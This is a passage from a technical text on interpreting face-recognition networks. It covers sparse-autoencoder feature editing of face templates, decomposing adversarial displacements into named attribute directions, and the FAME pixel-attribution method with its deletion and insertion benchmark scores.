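where $d_n$ is the direction of feature $n$ and $z_n$ its strength. The dictionary has 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active in an average template. Todorov and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of four recognition networks, two convolutional and two transformers, on about 17 million templates.

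To find a feature for "bald", CLIP was used to score the training photographs against prompts such as "bald person" and "thick hair". Features that were active much more often in the 1,024 highest-scoring photographs than in the 1,024 lowest-scoring ones became candidates. Each of the ten best candidates was checked on the 10,000 photographs that activated it most strongly, and kept only if CLIP classed at least 80% of them as bald. The chosen features reached between 92.3% and 100% on this check. The same procedure found features for "long red hair", "singing" and "forehead dot", which standard attribute lists tend to lack.

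Editing adds the feature's direction $d$, scaled to length 1, and restores the template's length:

$$x'=\frac{x+\alpha d}{\|x+\alpha d\|}$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, CLIP's baldness score for the decoded face rose by an average of 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network, while the example templates had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 to the originals. The team scored the results with different prompts from the ones used to choose the feature. For four other concepts, including sunglasses and a grey beard, faces decoded by the Deep Face Decoder and by Arc2Face changed in the same way, though by different amounts, which makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of one decoder.

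The team also reports that editing hardly affects identity. With $\alpha=1$ and a false-accept rate of 1%, even the most harmful feature raised the share of same-person pairs that failed to match from 0.20–0.33% to no more than 0.73%. But this test is loose, because a template can change a lot and still match. If the feature is at right angles to the template, an edit of that size turns the template by 45 degrees. If a second photograph of the person also has no component along the feature, a similarity of 0.70 would fall to about 0.49, still well above the match threshold. None of these tests compares an edited template with the template of a real photograph of the same person after such a change, for example one taken after they went bald.

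### Describing an adversarial displacement

An investigator could use such directions to describe an attack. Let $\Delta$ be the attacked template minus the clean one, and let $d_1,d_2,\dots$ be named directions of length 1. Then

$$\Delta=\sum_k c_k d_k+r$$

where the amounts $c_k$ make the remainder $r$ as short as possible.

Suppose Ana's attacked template has a cosine of 0.68 with her clean one. The displacement between them has length $\sqrt{2-2\times0.68}=0.80$. The investigator measures this displacement along three perpendicular directions and finds 0.32 along "glasses", 0.16 along "longer nose" and 0.08 along "head turned left". The squares of these components add up to 0.134, which is 21% of the squared displacement of 0.64, and the other 79% lies outside the three directions.

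Three random directions in 512 dimensions would explain only 0.6% on average, so 21% is far more than chance. Even so, "the attack added glasses" would describe this displacement poorly.

Real attribute directions often overlap. If the "older" direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the "glasses" direction, a displacement of 0.32 purely along "glasses" also measures 0.16 along "older", even with no separate change in age. The investigator therefore has to fit the amounts for all directions together instead of measuring each one separately.

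A large remainder could mean that the list is too short. It could also come from attributes that follow a curve, as pose does, or from movement towards the target, whose face may have none of the listed features. This remainder therefore differs from the one discussed earlier, which lay outside both the source's and the target's templates. These explanations need to be ruled out before a large remainder can suggest that the attack used directions in which ordinary faces rarely vary.

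Repeating the calculation for two ordinary photographs of Ana, and for the clean templates of Ana and the target, would provide baselines. If about 79% of those differences is also unexplained, the list is inadequate, but if only 30% is, the attack has moved the template in an unusual way.

SCOUT's dictionary also needs such a baseline, because its reconstructions of clean templates have cosines of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals. This means that 31% to 41% of a typical clean template, by squared length, is missing even without an attack. FaceMINT, an earlier sparse autoencoder in the same comparison, reconstructs templates almost perfectly, but it has 65,536 features and keeps 200 or 400 active per template. That many features could probably also fit much of an adversarial movement, so a small remainder would prove little.

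*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests another reading, based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. An attack could then change many features slightly, and the overlaps could add up to a large remainder made entirely of features the network normally uses. In toy models, the number of features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence from trained networks relies on indirect measures.

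No published study appears to have projected the displacement of an attacked face template onto named features. The closest precedent is *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024), which studied five classifiers of object photographs. The images were attacked to change their label from one of eight classes to another. PCA of the displacement $\Delta$ at a deep layer showed that it was concentrated in relatively few directions. For PGD on a ResNet-50, 2.7% of the 2,048 components explained half of the variation, but it took 23.7%, or about 485 components, to explain 90%.

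They then split the displacements into three components by another method and moved the clean features along one component at a time. Usually, one or two of the three could each change the label alone, though more slowly than the full displacement. Attacks on the same target class used similar components, even with different starting classes or algorithms. Because the team extracted the components from the attacks themselves, the components describe the displacement efficiently but don't tie it to anything a person would recognise.

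A similar test would work for faces. The investigator adds only the remainder $r$ to Ana's clean template, rescales the sum to the template's original length and compares it with the target. If the two still match, the named features weren't necessary for the attack.

### FAME: mapping the pixels that support a match

Directions in template space don't show where in the photograph a match comes from. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, turned LOTS, the attack described earlier, into a way of mapping this. Given two photographs with similarity $s$, they keep one template fixed and repeatedly change the other photograph $\bar x$ to lower $s$:

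$$\bar x\leftarrow\bar x-\eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\bar x}s}{\max|\nabla_{\bar x}s|}$$

The attack uses 500 steps with $\eta=1/255$. The map is the absolute difference between the changed and original photographs, converted to grey, blurred and scaled so that its largest value is 1. Bright areas show where the attack changed the photograph most to weaken the match.

The map looks like noise if it is blurred too little and highlights almost the whole face if it is blurred too much. Zhang and Günther set the blur to 7.7, which they call a standard deviation in one place and a kernel size in another. If it is a standard deviation in pixels, each changed pixel spreads over a patch about 18 pixels wide, or a sixth of the width of a 112-pixel crop. At that resolution, the map can show that the nose changed but can't narrow the change to a nostril.

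FAME also produces a map of "dissimilar" regions by raising $s$ instead of lowering it. The two gradients are opposites, so the absolute changes are identical after one step, and only later steps can make the maps differ. This may help explain why both maps highlighted shared facial structures in the frontal and profile examples.

Zhang and Günther tested three AdaFace networks on faces with sunglasses or scarves, on profile views and on surveillance photographs taken at three distances. They deleted pixels from one photograph in each pair, starting with the map's highest-ranked, and measured how quickly verification accuracy fell. They also inserted pixels into an empty picture in the same order. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. This table covers the deepest network, IResNet101.

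| Method | Sunglasses, deletion / insertion | Profile view, deletion / insertion | Distant camera, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 85.2 | 54.5 / 54.4 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4 / 91.2 | 56.3 / 96.1 | 51.4 / 58.8 |
| FGGB | 58.1 / 83.7 | 58.7 / 90.9 | 52.2 / 57.9 |
| FAME | 56.1 / 92.1 | 55.8 / 96.2 | 52.7 / 60.2 |

FAME clearly beats Grad-CAM but only slightly beats CorrRISE, which covers random patches and records the effect on similarity. CorrRISE and FGGB have better deletion scores than FAME on photographs taken from a distance. FAME takes about 3 seconds per pair, compared with 11 for CorrRISE and 14 for FGGB.

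Grad-CAM may have performed poorly because it assumes that each position in a late layer's feature map mainly reflects the pixels beneath it. It scores each position in the map, here a 7-by-7 grid, and enlarges the grid to cover the photograph, so each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 112-pixel crop. But every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the area that can influence one position grows with depth.

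Zhang and Günther tested the assumption that each grid position reflects the matching part of the photograph. For one position at a time, they changed the photograph to push that position's output towards zero. In the relatively shallow IResNet34, the changes stayed mostly local. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, positions in the top row depended on pixels near the centre of the face. An enlarged map could therefore highlight the forehead when the information came from the nose. They showed example images but did not measure how large the areas are or how much they vary between faces.

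Some networks avoid this problem by design. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) describes a system that compares patches as small as 28 by 28 pixels. When two photographs of the same person showed different poses, as few as 20% of the patches best matched the patch at the same position in the other photograph, so even small patches need to be compared with patches at other positions too.

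### Are the exploitable pixels the ones the network relies on?

FAME finds pixels that an attack can use to change the similarity score, and these may differ from the pixels that normally produce the score. Suppose the score equals 0.5 times the contrast around the eyes plus 2 times the strength of a faint grain on the forehead. If Ana's photograph has an eye contrast of 0.8 and a grain strength of 0.01, the eyes contribute 0.40 to her score and the grain contributes 0.02. But because FAME follows the gradient, it would change the forehead four times as much as the eyes and mark the forehead as more important.

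The deletion tests are evidence that this doesn't happen on a large scale. Removing the pixels that FAME ranks highest lowers accuracy quickly, even though removal is a different change from adversarial noise. However, most of the information in an aligned face lies near its centre, so a map that always highlighted the centre might also score well. Zhang and Günther didn't include such a map in their comparison. Deleting pixels also creates unnatural pictures, which can cause recognition errors unrelated to the missing features.

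In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) offer some support for the objection. They replaced the eyes, nose or mouth in photographs with those of other people, and looked for neurons in VGG-Face that changed when a feature changed and stayed steady when it was kept. They then strengthened these neurons, weakened the others and flagged any photograph whose predicted identity changed as a result. This caught 94% of attacked photographs on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones. The result suggests that many attacks worked largely through neurons not tied to those features. None of the attacks was adaptive, so the 94% detection rate is weak evidence of the detector's value as a defence.

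The two findings are compatible. An attack can change the pixels of the nose, for example by adding fine grain, without changing the shape a person sees. FAME takes absolute values and blurs them, which removes the pattern and keeps only its location. A bright nose on the map shows that changes there affect the match, but not that the network compared nose shapes.

A FAME map made from clean photographs also doesn't show which regions a particular attack acted through. Looking at the attack's noise doesn't help much if it came from FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. A more direct test is to restore the original pixels in one region at a time and recompute the template. If restoring the area around the eyes raises the similarity to Ana from 0.25 to 0.60, while restoring an equally large area of cheek raises it only to 0.30, the noise around the eyes caused most of the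 drop in similarity. The investigator should also run the test in reverse, adding the noise to one region of the clean photograph at a time, because regions can interact and the two tests may give different results.
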